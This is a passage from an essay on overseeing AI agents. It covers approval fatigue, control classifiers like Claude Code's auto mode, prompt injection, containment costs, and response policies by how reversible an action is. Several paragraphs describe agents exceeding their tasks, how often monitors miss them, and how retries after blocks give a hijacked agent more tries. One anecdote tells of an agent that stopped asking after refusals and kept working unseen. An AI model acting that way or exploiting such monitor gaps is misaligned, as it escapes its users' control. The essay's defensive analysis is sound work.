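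People without software backgrounds did better in a different test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to an airport, while 21% approved a public post about the user's travels. The difference from Anthropic's result may be partly because the requests described each action in plain language and there were only 18 of them.

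Yan also let some participants set rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that these rules referred to them. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish why. A company can't assume that employees will be stricter because they wrote the policy.

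Developers describe similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026). Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. They paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain privileges. Nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, which is reasonable for preventing database deletion but doesn't help against data theft, which mostly requires read access. However, most said they would never let an agent see sensitive data.

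Knowing about the danger may not make developers check an agent's actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none.

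Reviewers' behavior also appears to change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote fewer comments. The agents' code may have improved, so some of the extra trust could be justified.

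The chance of attack needed to justify a hold rises if reviewers miss most attacks. If they catch 13.6%, a hold avoids an average of $6,800 of a $50,000 loss and is justified at a 0.7% chance of attack. If they catch only 5%, the chance must be about 2%. Poor reviewers also strengthen the case for stopping the agent outright. If stopping it cost $2,000 in a false alarm but prevented the whole loss in an attack, it would cost $1,950 more than a hold in the first case and save an average of $43,200 more in the second. Stopping would then be the better choice once the chance of attack exceeded about 4%.

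### Asking fewer and better questions

Companies can reduce how often an agent asks for approval by letting it work freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code's requests with sandboxing. The benefit depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, and an office assistant that must write to people outside the company can't do all its work inside one.

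Otherwise, people find ways to avoid the questions. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

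An approval request at the example firm should therefore describe the consequence: "Send the salaries of 1,000 employees to an address the company has never used." It should also include the reason approval is needed. It should go to someone who isn't trying to finish the task, because the employee waiting for the agent has a reason to click "approve".

Users may review a whole plan more carefully than they review each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. But a developer may reject a plan because it is a poor way to build the software, so this doesn't show that people would recognise an attack in one. An injected instruction can also reach the agent after the user has approved the plan.

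### Minutes for the thief, hours for the analyst

Data can be stolen before a later investigation begins. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) found that the fastest attackers stole data 72 minutes after first gaining access. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Another campaign, which abused stolen access to AI models, made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

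Analysts are much slower. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports a survey in which the median alert waited 23 minutes before anyone opened it, and a thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes. Waiting at least an hour for Microsoft's audit log would bring the total to more than two hours. In that time, an agent at the example firm normally reads about 90 documents, while a hijacked agent reading one per second would read more than 7,500. The survey also found that the average organisation never investigated 28% of its alerts.

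Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee a quick response either. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* found that 68% of organisations detected identity attacks within 24 hours, but only 55% contained them in that time.

Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Prophet all sell products that promise a faster response, and the first two were describing extreme cases. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median intrusion in its 2025 cases went undetected for 14 days, so slow investigations still catch intruders who stay. But it also found that one group of intruders sometimes hands its access to another in under 30 seconds, which can turn a minor alert into a serious break-in.

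### Automatic containment

Software that checks an action before it happens avoids most of this delay. After finding credentials that had already left Uber, Li and colleagues added hooks that block serious leaks in real time.

Claude Code's auto mode is the most detailed public example of automatic containment for agents. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

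In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work. A false block usually led to only one retry, which costs less than interrupting work for any human review. If the retry costs ten cents and a theft costs $50,000, blocking a call is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is at least two in a million.

The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

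Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier added. Willison still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

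Letting an agent continue after a block is also risky if an attacker controls the agent, because each retry is another chance to get past the block. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A firm that suspects a hijacking should remove the agent's ability to send anything outside the firm, so that even a clever second attempt fails.

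Containment can also go too far, since an attacker who can't steal anything might still set off alarms to stop the firm's work. Account lockouts have this weakness because anyone who enters enough wrong passwords can lock out the owner. At the example firm, an outsider could email all 1,000 agents a crude injection that none of them would obey. If the firm then held one action per agent, the email would cost it $50,000, as much as the theft it fears. If it revoked every agent's credentials at $2,000 each, the cost would be $2 million. The attacker could do it again the next day, and the firm might well turn the control off.

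The firm can reduce this risk by matching its response to what the attacker controls. If an email contains suspicious text, the firm can quarantine the email and restart the task without it. Stopping the agent because of the text alone would let any stranger halt its work by sending such an email. If the agent starts searching for salaries after reading the email, the firm has a better reason to stop it, because an attacker has to mislead the agent to cause that search.

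The firm could also limit how many agents its software may stop in an hour without a person's approval. A thief who had compromised hundreds of agents would benefit from that limit, so once it is reached, the software should still block sensitive data from leaving but let the agents continue other work. These blocks should expire or go to a named person for review. Otherwise, a false alarm on Friday evening could stop work until Monday.

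### Matching the response to the action

The best response also depends on whether the firm can undo the action. The Five Eyes agencies favour reversible actions for agents. Auto mode similarly lets agents read files freely and edit files within a project, where version control can restore the old text, but it checks riskier actions such as shell commands.

That arrangement suits a company worried about damage better than one worried about theft. Reading a salary file doesn't alter any data, and the company can contain the exposure while the file stays inside its systems, but it can't take the file back once the agent has sent it to an outsider.

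| Action at the example firm | Can the firm undo it? | Response to a weak signal | Response to a strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary project file | Yes, until the content leaves | Log only | Block messages to outsiders |
| Read salaries or takeover plans | Yes, until the content leaves | Block messages to outsiders for the rest of the session | Stop the agent |
| Edit a file that has a version history | Yes | Log only | Stop the agent and restore the file |
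| Send a message to a new outside address | No | Delay it, and hold it if it contains sensitive data | Block it and stop the agent |
| Pay a new account or delete data without a backup | Rarely | Hold it for a second person, even without a signal | Block it, stop the agent and revoke its credentials |

Perhaps only a few actions need the strictest treatment. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in its study of agents that use its developer interface. The share would probably be higher for agents that work as office assistants, because a large part of their job is emailing customers, which counts as irreversible.

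The firm could make some emails reversible by holding them in an outbox for ten minutes. In the earlier example, 500 of its 10,000 daily sessions sent a message to a new destination and 200 opened sensitive data that the task didn't need. If these were independent, about ten sessions a day would do both. Software could send those ten to a reviewer, at a cost of about $500 a day, and release the other messages automatically. The outbox would break even if it stopped one $50,000 theft every 100 days. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of thefts, thieves would have to try about once a fortnight for it to break even.
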